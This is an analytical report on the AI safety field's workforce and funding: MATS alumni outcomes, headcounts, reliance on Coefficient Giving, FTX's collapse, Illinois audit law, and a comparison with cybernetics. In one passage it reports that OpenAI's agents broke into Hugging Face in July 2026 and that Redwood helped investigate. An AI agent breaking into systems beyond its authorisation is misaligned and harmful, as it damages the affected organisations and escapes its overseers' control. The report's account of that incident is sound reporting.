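In 2024 MATS surveyed its alumni. Seventy-two replied, 46% of those asked, and 78% of them were doing alignment work. That is about 56 people out of some 157. We don't know what the other 85 were doing, but we can work out the extremes:

- If none of them did alignment work, the true share was 56/157, or 36%.
- If all of them did, it was (56 + 85)/157, or 90%.

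The true share is probably well inside this range. Alumni with good jobs are more likely to answer a survey from a program that helped them, but many of them ignore surveys. If half of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the share for all alumni would be 63%.

MATS later gave a higher figure. In its call for the program after summer 2025, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In the call for summer 2026, it dropped the date restriction and said "about 80%" of alumni. MATS didn't explain in either call how it got the number. It may have looked up alumni individually, which would avoid missing replies but require someone to decide which jobs counted. Adding "security" also makes the category broader than the alignment work in the 2024 survey, so the two figures don't show an improvement.

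Christopher Clay independently got a similar result. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?* he examined over 600 profiles from nine programs, including MATS and GovAI, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. But heworked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of safety work. He calls the result directional. About a third of the profiles came from MATS, so he was partly counting the same people. The profiles also included current participants, who would raise the figure if he counted them as working in the field.

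The unsigned analysis of admissions includes a page of results from a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, which had 123 respondents. The analysis doesn't name a publisher either, so these may not be MATS's own findings, although whoever wrote it had access to application records that MATS would normally keep private. The results are also inconsistent. The table shows that between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, but the summary below it gives a range of 50% to over 80%. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the newest cohort as working at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe because they had barely started their extension. These percentages are better left out, at least until MATS publishes its own.

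The most detailed evidence is older and less favorable. Thirty-six people took part in the four-month extension in 2024, and 18 of them answered questions roughly five months after it ended. MATS reported that 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% had no job. The full-time share for all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on what the other 18 were doing.

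Six of the 18 were independent researchers, who usually live on short grants or savings. They worked in AI safety, but they had no employer who would need to replace them if they left. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. To its credit, MATS published this and called the unemployment of three alumni a partial failure of its own preparation for life after the program.

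### Would they have come anyway?

MATS chooses people who already want to work on AI safety and are good at research, and some of them would have found jobs without it. Even a perfect count of alumni therefore wouldn't show how many careers the program created.

80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time jobs in AI safety. It assumes the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers. This is a reasonable approach, but the 10% is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

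MATS could better measure its effect on careers by following the people it nearly admitted, such as the 63 or so applicants it put on a waiting list for summer 2026. Selection seems to involve a good deal of luck. According to the unsigned analysis, the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. The last people admitted and the first people left out should therefore be quite similar, and comparing their careers after three years would give a fair idea of what MATS added. Some of those left out will join another program, so the comparison would measure the value of MATS over the next best option.

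### Getting in and staying in

A first job is weak evidence that someone will still be in the field when today's senior researchers retire. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows find work in AI safety, and each year 10% of those who remain leave. After ten years, about 28 are left, compared with about 48 if only 5% leave each year. At the 10% rate, placing 90 fellows instead of 80 would add only about three people after ten years, so keeping people matters much more than placing a few extra ones.

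No program seems to have published how many of a given year's fellows were still in the field three or more years later. MATS could publish this now, since its earliest fellows finished several years ago. Its 80% figure doesn't measure how many stay that long, because it combines those early fellows with a much larger number of recent ones.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* (2026), whose author spent a summer at an office shared by many safety organizations, suggests that training programs may pay too little attention to whether careers last. Programs can easily count applications, graduates and first jobs. If someone leaves after six months because of a bad manager or a partner who can't move to California, the program may still have recorded a success.

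The same post reports a survey of around 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. In it, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and many people in demanding jobs think about leaving but stay. Still, the percentages are high enough that people trying to build a lasting field should want to know how many actually leave.

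### How many people work in AI safety?

The best available headcount comes from a list of safety organizations compiled in September 2025. It shows about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in the same author's 2022 estimate. The table sorts the organizations by type of employer, omitting three that had closed and counting Apart Research once, although it appears twice on the list.

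| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 90 | 20 | 10% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 17% |
| Governments | 51 | 85 | 12% |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and independent researchers | 337 | 331 | 61% |
| Total | 614 | 489 | 100% |

A few organizations could go in a different row without changing the main result. By this count, most of the field works for nonprofits and small companies, which have neither a university's permanence nor a large company's income.

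The author found organizations with an AI research tool and estimated their staff from their websites. Readers pointed out both overcounting and undercounting. One, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. Another, an academic working on technical safety, objected that the list leaves out many researchers whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organizations, and expected this to be the larger error. The author agreed that the list measures employment at safety organizations, as a proxy for the field.

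The company figures are especially doubtful. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reportedly counted 373 people focused on AI safety at the companies, including about 200 at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 25. Replacing the list's 110 company staff with her 373 would raise the total to almost 1,370 and the companies' share to 27%. But her definition of a safety job was unclear and may have included people who moderate content or write usage policies.

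The programs' own figures don't fit the headcount well. BlueDot's nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time safety jobs would make up about 90% of the list. MATS's 80% would add over 350 people, although some took both programs. Either the field is much larger than the list, or BlueDot counts many jobs that wouldn't qualify for it. No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist.

### More fellows than jobs

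Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support newcomers, estimated that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 would complete other kinds. That total is roughly twice as many people as the 2025 list has in the whole field.

Technical employment on the list grew by about 21% a year, or about 130 new posts a year from a base of 620. Even if the list missed three-quarters of the field, there would be only about 520 new posts for 2,000 research fellows.

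This comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because some fellows are students who go back to finish a degree, others replace people who leave, and some attend more than one program. Clay found that 21.5% of the people in his data had done at least one other fellowship, and among fellows of ERA, a program based in Cambridge, 20.2% did another one afterwards. Even so, the gap is large enough that many of the 2,000 will probably have to work elsewhere, and some may do useful safety work in ordinary machine-learning jobs.

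A large pool of candidates may make early careers less secure, because employers who can easily replace a fellow have less reason to offer long contracts.

### From fellow to senior researcher

The early steps of an AI safety career are fairly clear. A newcomer might take a BlueDot course, do a fellowship and its extension, and then look for a junior research post, after which the path depends on the employer.

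Large companies offer the most complete career path. Someone can join as a research engineer, begin to choose her own projects and eventually lead a team, with good pay throughout. But these jobs are hard to get. Fellows in the 2024 extension worried about companies that wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Companies also mostly choose engineers they already employ, who know their systems, to build safety measures into products.

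Nonprofits are easier to enter but often too small to offer promotion. Of the 66 active technical groups on the 2025 list, 38 had five people or fewer. A researcher at one of these may have to join another organization or found one to get a senior post. MATS said that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. This is impressive, but it also means fairly inexperienced people are running some of the organizations that the next fellows will join.

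Government institutes have experienced technical staff and can offer long contracts. But some posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and most require living in or near a capital city. Civil servants also often get promoted by moving to another subject, so a successful government career can easily take them out of AI safety.

In all three, the hardest step for a promising junior seems to be becoming a researcher who can work without much supervision. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They said they had too few senior researchers to supervise more juniors, even where they had the money to hire more juniors. They therefore looked for recruits who needed little help, and relied on references from people they already trusted. Some thought a three-month project was too short to show whether a fellow could work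 independently.

The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it. An experienced engineer can spot bad code from a model that a beginner may accept. If employers respond by hiring fewer beginners, they could be more productive for a while but later find that nobody has the experience they want. A single employer has little reason to prevent this, because a junior researcher it trains may leave for a competitor.

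MATS describes these results as impressions rather than a quantitative study. As a training program, it also benefits from the belief that the field is short of talent, although the finding that senior people are scarce serves its interests less well because it mostly trains junior people.

### Who trains the mentors?

A MATS cohort has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. This is good for the fellows, but it takes a lot of senior researchers' time. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. If these employers stopped letting their researchers mentor outsiders, MATS could lose much of its teaching capacity without losing any funding.

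No program seems to exist mainly to train mentors, who learn by supervising people, as professors do. Some MATS alumni have become mentors. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, went through MATS, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and now mentors MATS fellows. The share of mentors who are former fellows would be the simplest measure of whether the programs are producing their own replacement mentors, and MATS could calculate it from records it already has.

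Recruiting experienced people from other fields would be quicker than waiting for junior researchers to mature, but hiring them can also be difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side, describes one organization that received 670 applications for a single post. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, while some posts stayed empty for months.

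The employers had reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work. Most of the 18 professionals in the study came through outreach from the same team's earlier article on talent pipelines in AI safety, so they may not be typical of people trying to enter the field. But if employers need senior people as badly as they told MATS, eight months is a long time to spend choosing one.

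### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

OpenAI has disbanded several teams that outsiders might have thought were permanent. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The work was supposed to take four years, but both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

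That October, OpenAI disbanded a second team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up a third team, a small one that had worked on explaining and protecting the company's mission, and moved its members to other jobs.

These teams depended considerably on their founders, since two of the three ended when their leaders left. Their budgets didn't protect them, because researchers have no right to the computing power their company promises them.

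However, few of them seem to have had trouble finding other work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead a similar team, and OpenAI moved many others to different parts of the company. Their skills were valuable to any AI company, so their careers were more secure than their teams. This security helps the field less than it helps the researchers, because they can also find jobs outside safety. Clay estimated that about 30 people in his data, 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

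A company job gives a researcher more security than a two-year grant, but it protects the research less than a professorship does. Both the researcher and the research would be more secure if someone outside the company could require the work to continue.

### Could audit laws create permanent jobs?

Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Starting in 2028, developers of the most advanced models will have to pay for an independent audit every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York require companies to publish their safety practices but not to have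 them audited.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* covers much of what AI safety's founders worry about. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model materially contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. One example it gives is expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills covered in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Illinois has created demand for auditors, but AB 1405 doesn't seem to require any developer to hire one. The California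 Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an official analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes it as setting minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for.

A law requiring AI developers to have independent audits could support jobs in a way that grants can't, because developers would have to pay for audits every year, even if they lost interest in safety. American securities laws did this for accountants in the 1930s by requiring audits of companies that sold shares to the public. Accountancy firms could then hire trainees and promote some of them to partner, because they knew the work would continue. With a similar requirement in AI, a MATS fellow could join an audit firm, learn from senior auditors and stay for thirty years without applying for a grant.

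Audits may create few jobs at first. If eight companies were large enough for the audit requirement and each audit kept six people busy all year, that would be 48 jobs, about 4% of the workforce on the 2025 list. The number could grow as more companies qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models now exceed the law's computing-power threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of audits will grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can train many models and the audit requirement applies to companies above the revenue limit.

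The auditors' duties matter even more. The Illinois audit checks compliance. If that mostly means comparing a company's records with its published safety plan, accountants, lawyers and cybersecurity consultants could do nearly all of it, and the large accountancy firms already employ thousands of them. But if auditors have to test the models themselves, for instance to find out whether a safeguard stops someone from getting help with a weapon, they will need people with the skills that MATS teaches.

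Developers will also pay the firms that judge them, so an auditor may be reluctant to upset a large client. Strict independence rules would help, but they could make it harder for people to move between auditors and AI companies, which is how many of them now gain experience. The demand isn't completely secure either, because Illinois could repeal the law before the first audit, and Congress could override it.

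Audit fees also pay mainly for applying existing tests. An auditor can check every year whether a company ran its tests for deception, but someone else may have to work out whether those tests would catch a model that was good at deception.

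## What would happen if AI safety's main funders left?

If Coefficient Giving left and nobody replaced it, AI safety would lose a little over half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026, compared with more than two-thirds if this had happened in 2025. Some organizations depend on Coefficient far more than the field does. For example, MATS received about 96% of its cash donations from Coefficient in 2025.

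### Who pays for AI safety?

The newest overall figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund, an online platform for funding projects, compiled them from grant databases, job advertisements and private messages, and describes many of them as best guesses. The first two rows of the table are sums of these figures. The government row covers only the British and American institutes' own budgets.

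| Source | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Public grants in 2025; planned commitments in 2026 |
| Other philanthropies | $157 million | $852 million | Seven funders in 2025, twelve in 2026 |
| AI companies' own teams | Gap | Gap | Companies rarely disclose it |
| Governments | About $100 million | About $100 million | Two institutes, without their grants to outsiders |

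Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its safety giving has grown quickly. Coefficient reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

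A commitment made in one year can cover several years of spending. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, can all count as 2026 giving even though it covers three years. The field will therefore spend less in 2026 than the table suggests, and some of the money will still be paying salaries in 2028.

We can only estimate company spending by guessing the cost per person. Olson counted 373 people focused on safety at the companies in 2026. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be about $370 million, and at $3 million each it would be $1.1 billion. The companies could therefore be spending less than philanthropists gave in 2025, or about twice as much. Universities also pay many professors who work on safety, and nobody seems to have added up those salaries either.

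### How concentrated is the money?

Most philanthropic grants go to nonprofits and universities, so Coefficient's share of them is a reasonable measure of funder concentration for that part of the field. In 2025 it was

409 / (409 + 157) = 72%.

Coefficient's share doesn't depend much on which funding is counted. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead, its share would be 69%. Manifund gives no 2025 total for Astralis, a newer foundation, and leaves the Future of Life Institute's $7 million out of its main table. Adding that $7 million and a guess of $20 million for Astralis to the original total would also make the share 69%.

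For 2026, the same calculation puts Coefficient's share at 54% (1,000 / 1,852). That would be a large improvement in one year, but it relies on several forecasts. The least certain is the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November and will spend some of the money on biological defences and young people's use of AI. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share is 62%. Announced money also doesn't always arrive. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once planned to give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found little sign that it had.

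Some of the funding that appears independent of Moskovitz also comes from him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34 million in grants in 2025 and $63 million in its main 2026 round. Tallinn is paying for $34 million of the 2026 grants. Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, is paying for the other $29 million, which accounts for the increase.

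### Removing Coefficient Giving

The first row of the table below shows what would be left if Coefficient had made no grants in 2026, every other funder gave what Manifund expects, and nobody replaced the missing money. The second row also removes Moskovitz's money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $5 million he was expected to give through a new grant round called Lightcone Commons, and $11 million in grants from BlueDot, which relies on Coefficient. The third row shows what would be left if the OpenAI Foundation's money didn't arrive.

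| What is missing | Money left | Share of the expected $1,852 million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $852 million | 46% |
| Also Moskovitz's other gifts and BlueDot's grants | $807 million | 44% |
| Also the OpenAI Foundation | $557 million | 30% |

The same exercise for 2025 leaves $157 million, or 28%.

If only Moskovitz and Tuna left, Coefficient might keep going with other donors' money. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If a fifth of its AI money also came from such donors and they stayed, the share left in the second row would rise from 44% to 54%.

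The money left in either of the first two rows is more than all the philanthropic money in 2025. By that measure, losing Coefficient would set the field back only a year or so. But the remaining funders chose their own grantees, and Coefficient's grantees would have to compete for money already meant for others. Many of them would also have hired people on the assumption that their budgets would keep growing.

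AI safety organizations would have some time to adjust. If Coefficient honours its existing grants, many could continue until 2028 or 2029. Redwood Research, for example, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy, recently got more than $70 million for two years.

Replacing Coefficient's judgment could be harder than replacing its money. Manifund estimates that the funders in its table have about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year. A recruitment post has reason to make the job sound important, but the estimate is believable because a typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A donor who wanted to take over would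 first have to hire people who could tell good proposals from bad ones.

### MATS and other organizations

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the program's donations by date and donor. MATS received $20.9 million in cash gifts in 2025, of which $20.0 million came from Coefficient and Good Ventures. Without those two funders, it would have received about $880,000, or 4% of the total. At $27,000 for each fellow's stipend and computing budget, that would cover about 32 fellows for one program, with nothing left for housing, offices or staff.

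In 2024 Coefficient provided 65% of MATS's funding, but that figure probably understates its share. Another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handled MATS's finances before MATS became independent, and some of that may be money Coefficient had earlier given for the program. Without those transfers, Coefficient's share is 85%. The apparent rise in MATS's dependence on Coefficient as it grew is therefore probably overstated.

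The largest payment in 2025 was $11.8 million, almost exactly half of a two-year, $23.6 million grant recorded in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. The entry gives a start date of May 2025. If that is right, the commitment ends in about May 2027, so MATS had about six months of it left in November 2026. Coefficient may well renew the grant, as it has supported MATS since 2019.

An organization with several funders can still depend mostly on one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments totaling more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million in September 2025. If the announced total included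 that grant, as seems likely, Coefficient provided as much as 95% of the money.

Good Ventures has already left part of the field, which a funder can do even while its total giving rises. In 2024 it stopped funding several kinds of work, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had to appeal to the public for donations. Lightcone survived, and Moskovitz now donates to its grant round. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* acknowledges that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and asks other donors to do so.

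### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of AI safety's most important donors within a year. His FTX Future Fund opened that February, and by September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants.

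People who had been promised money but not paid lost it. Those already paid were at risk too, because the administrators of the bankruptcy had to find money for FTX's customers and could try to reclaim recent gifts. Several recipients became involved:

- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.
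- Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022.
- The administrators sought nearly $5 million from Lightcone and asked for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

Anthropic was much better protected than a nonprofit would have been. FTX had invested $500 million in it in exchange for shares, so FTX's administrators could sell those shares to other investors, for over $1.3 billion, and Anthropic didn't have to pay anything back. A nonprofit has no shares to give its donors, and it may already have spent a gift on salaries by the time it is asked to return the money.

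When the Future Fund closed, its prize for essays on the future of AI, worth up to $1.5 million, ended too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, later ran a similar contest with $225,000 in prizes. Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023, although its leaders also doubted whether the offices were doing good. No major safety research organization seems to have closed because of FTX alone. Individuals and new projects probably lost the most, but their losses are easy to miss because they leave few records. Trace, a grants database run by Manifund, includes the Future Fund's archived grants, which researchers could use to find out what happened to each recipient.

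Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in these areas while it decided what it could afford, then replaced part of the FTX money by inviting applications from people who had lost their grants. Meta's share price had fallen by about three-quarters in just over a year, reducing Moskovitz's fortune at the same time as Bankman-Fried's disappeared. So the two largest sources of money were less independent than they had looked.

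Two new funders, Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also began making grants in 2023. According to *Regranting in 2026*, four of Manifund's grantmakers gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organization with $160 million from Coefficient. This is one of Manifund's best cases, chosen for a fundraising post, but it shows that small funders could still start a research group when the largest funder was short of money.

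Grants from effective altruism, the charitable movement that produced both funders, have fallen since 2022. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought the fall came entirely from global health, while funding for other causes had held steady or grown. So AI safety funding seems to have recovered fairly quickly. However, ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and public interest in AI would have brought in new money anyway. FTX was also not the field's largest long-term funder. Its collapse shows that AI safety could withstand losing a large donor while a larger one remained, and it left the field more dependent on the remaining donor.

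### Why company money carries a different risk

A company that funds safety research pays people to find faults in its own products. Customers and regulators may give it reasons to keep funding this work long after a philanthropist has lost interest, but those reasons are weaker for research that might lead it to delay a release.

The company can also move researchers to other work at any time, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its superalignment team. A nonprofit losing its funder can usually look for another before its grant expires, but a company team whose project is cancelled can't normally take its computers and unreleased models elsewhere.

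Safety researchers' independence from AI companies matters most when something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood had received $36m from Coefficient the previous November. If OpenAI had been Redwood's main funder, outsiders would have had good reason to doubt Redwood's findings. They might still wonder about access, because OpenAI decided whom to let in.

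Company funding for outside researchers has been fairly small and short-lived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, started a fund of over $10 million in 2023 but announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and seems to be winding it down. In October, Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years, which could be very useful but can't be used to pay staff.

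If Coefficient left, AI companies' safety teams would probably survive. A larger share of the remaining safety researchers would then work for the companies whose systems they study, and fewer outsiders could check their claims.

### Has the base become broader since 2025?

In a July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the compiler found it striking that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

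There has been some progress since. Astralis, which raised and spent its first $30 million in 18 months, planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million, to be spent over three to seven years. Spread over seven years, his money would make up about 1% of the philanthropic total, but that is an unusually long commitment for this field.

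Public research agencies have begun to fund AI safety too. AI Forge, run by the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Britain's research agency ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in offering up to $10 million for research on how AI systems behave together. These are small sums, but the agencies have budgets and expert reviewers that don't depend on any AI safety donor.

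Meanwhile, some older funding sources have shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, mostly in small grants, closed in August 2026. Its successor started with about $0.9 million. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships. Students and independent researchers can have fewer places to apply even when a field's total funding grows.

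The largest new source of funding could be people who own shares in AI companies. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have philanthropic assets of about $370 billion. If they gave away 10% a year, and 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would get $370 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in 2025. But much of this wealth depends on the two companies selling shares to the public at high prices. Coefficient says it doesn't know how much will arrive, or when.

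TNW points out that this would make safety funding depend on the value of the companies that need watching. If their share prices crashed, there could be less money for independent testing just when the companies were cutting costs. When Coefficient invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it and Good Ventures by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy grants can't raise the value of their own holdings. This removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't protect the field from a crash.

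None of the new donors seems to have endowed a safety research organization. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is like an endowment for the foundation itself, which could spend the income on curing diseases instead of on AI safety. At a payout of 4% a year, MATS would need an endowment of about $296 million, almost a third of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, to replace the $11.8 million a year from its two-year grant.

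Many donors also think that the next few years matter most. Coefficient argues that money received today is worth more than money in two years, because organizations need time to hire and grow. If powerful AI arrives soon, an endowment would lock up funds when they are most needed. But if it takes twenty years, the field will have failed to secure later income while funding was plentiful.

### Didn't other fields start with one funder?

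Young fields normally depend on one funder, because someone has to pay before universities and governments see a reason to. Coefficient's large share of AI safety funding is therefore not a sign of failure. If Coefficient left, the field's survival would depend on what it had secured by then.

Molecular biology depended heavily on the Rockefeller Foundation in the 1930s. Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's natural sciences work, gave the field its name in 1938. When the foundation turned to agriculture and other subjects in the 1950s, many scientists it had supported held permanent university posts, and the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation were paying for much of the research. Regardless of what the foundation decided, these federal agencies wanted results for medicine and basic science.

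The John M. Olin Foundation played a similar role in the economic analysis of law. It spent about $68 million on the field and then closed in 2005, as its founder had wanted. By then, leading American law schools had tenured professors who used economics to teach ordinary subjects such as contracts and competition law. Students would still need those courses, just as they still wanted biomedical engineering degrees after the Whitaker Foundation closed.

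These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often a dominant funder leaves a field in good condition. Military funding gave von Foerster's cybernetics laboratory almost nothing permanent. But he lacked both advantages of the three foundation cases, in which the funder withdrew gradually or with plenty of warning and another funder already had its own reason to continue.

Philanthropists have mostly funded AI safety through independent nonprofits, which can move much faster than universities but have no tuition fees and rarely have customers who would cover most of their costs. Coefficient could reduce this dependence on donors by helping universities create permanent posts, as Whitaker did, or by helping public agencies build research programs that the agencies would fund themselves. Moskovitz and Tuna want to give away most of their fortune during their lifetimes, so their money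 will run out eventually even if they never lose interest in AI safety.

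## How do AI safety's counts compare with those of cybernetics at its peak?

In late 2026, AI safety has fewer degree programs, journals and societies than cybernetics had at its peak. It almost certainly has more money, and it puts far more newcomers through short training programs. These largest leads are also the hardest to measure, because nobody seems to know how much money cybernetics had or how many people worked on it.

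### The two fields side by side

In the table below, a "count" is a total of things one can list individually, an "estimate" is a calculation or someone's rounded figure, and "unknown" means no reliable figure seems to exist.

| Marker | Cybernetics at its peak | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| University departments | Count: at least 2, both British (1970s) | Count: none known (2026) |
| Permanent posts created for the field | Unknown, apart from 1 full-time chair at Brunel (about 1970) | Count: 2, or 5 with AI security and trust (2025 to 2026) |
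| Professors in other subjects who work on it | Unknown | Count: 102 names. Estimate: about 190 people (2025 to 2026) |
| Degree programs | Count: at least 4 (about 1972 to the early 1980s) | Count: at least 2, both doctoral (2026) |
| Doctorates awarded | Unknown | Unknown |
| Journals | Count: at least 5 Western (1970s) and 6 in the Soviet bloc (1965) | Count: 1 (2026) |
| Societies | Count: at least 3 (by 1978) | Count: 1 (2026) |
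| Size of a leading society | Estimate: under 400 members (late 1970s) | Estimate: over 800 people at its conference (2026) |
| State institutes | Estimate: 9 to 11, all Soviet (end of 1965) | Count: at least 9, in eight countries and the EU (2026) |
| Short research fellowships | Unknown, with no close counterpart | Estimate: about 2,000 people (2026) |
| People employed | Unknown | Estimate: about 1,100 (2025) |
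| Money | Unknown | Estimate: $566 million from philanthropists (2025) |

Cybernetics is ahead of AI safety on most counts available for both fields. The exceptions are the number of state institutes, which is roughly equal, and the size of a society.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI safety because the markers in the cybernetics column come from across that field's best years, 1965 to the late 1970s. Cybernetics may never have had them all at once.

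AI safety is also much younger. Ten years have passed since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, while most of the cybernetics figures date from 17 to 30 years after Wiener's book. In 1958, when cybernetics was ten years old, von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) had just opened and the American Society for Cybernetics did not exist. The University of Reading had a cybernetics department by 1967, 19 years after the book. AI safety could match that if a university created an AI safety department by 2035.

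### How much larger is science now?

Science has grown since the 1960s, so 100 professors are a smaller share of it now than they would have been then. American universities awarded 16,340 research doctorates in 1965 and 58,131 in 2024, about 3.6 times as many, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*.

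Money is harder to compare. In the center's *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*, federal spending on basic and applied research rises from $4.2 billion in fiscal year 1965 to a preliminary $95.2 billion in 2025. That is 22.4 times as much, but most of the increase is inflation. Prices across the whole economy rose 7.8 times, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, so after inflation research spending grew

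22.4 / 7.8 = 2.9 times.

Adjusted for consumer prices, which rose by a factor of 10.2 according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, the growth is only by a factor of 2.2. A field that had kept its share of American science since 1965 would therefore be between 2.2 and 3.6 times as large today.

The starting year also matters. American universities doubled the number of doctorates they awarded each year between 1965 and 1972, while federal research spending fell slightly after inflation. The yearly number of doctorates has grown only 1.8 times since 1972.

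### Would AI safety still lead on professors?

Nobody has compiled a list of cybernetics professors to set beside AI safety's 102 names, but we can work out how long such a list would have to be. Dividing AI safety's figures by the growth of science since 1965 gives the number of professors that would have made up the same share of science then:

| AI safety now | Divided by 3.6 (doctorates) | Divided by 2.2 (spending, using consumer prices) |
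|---|---|---|
| 102 names | 28 | 46 |
| About 190 people | 53 | 86 |

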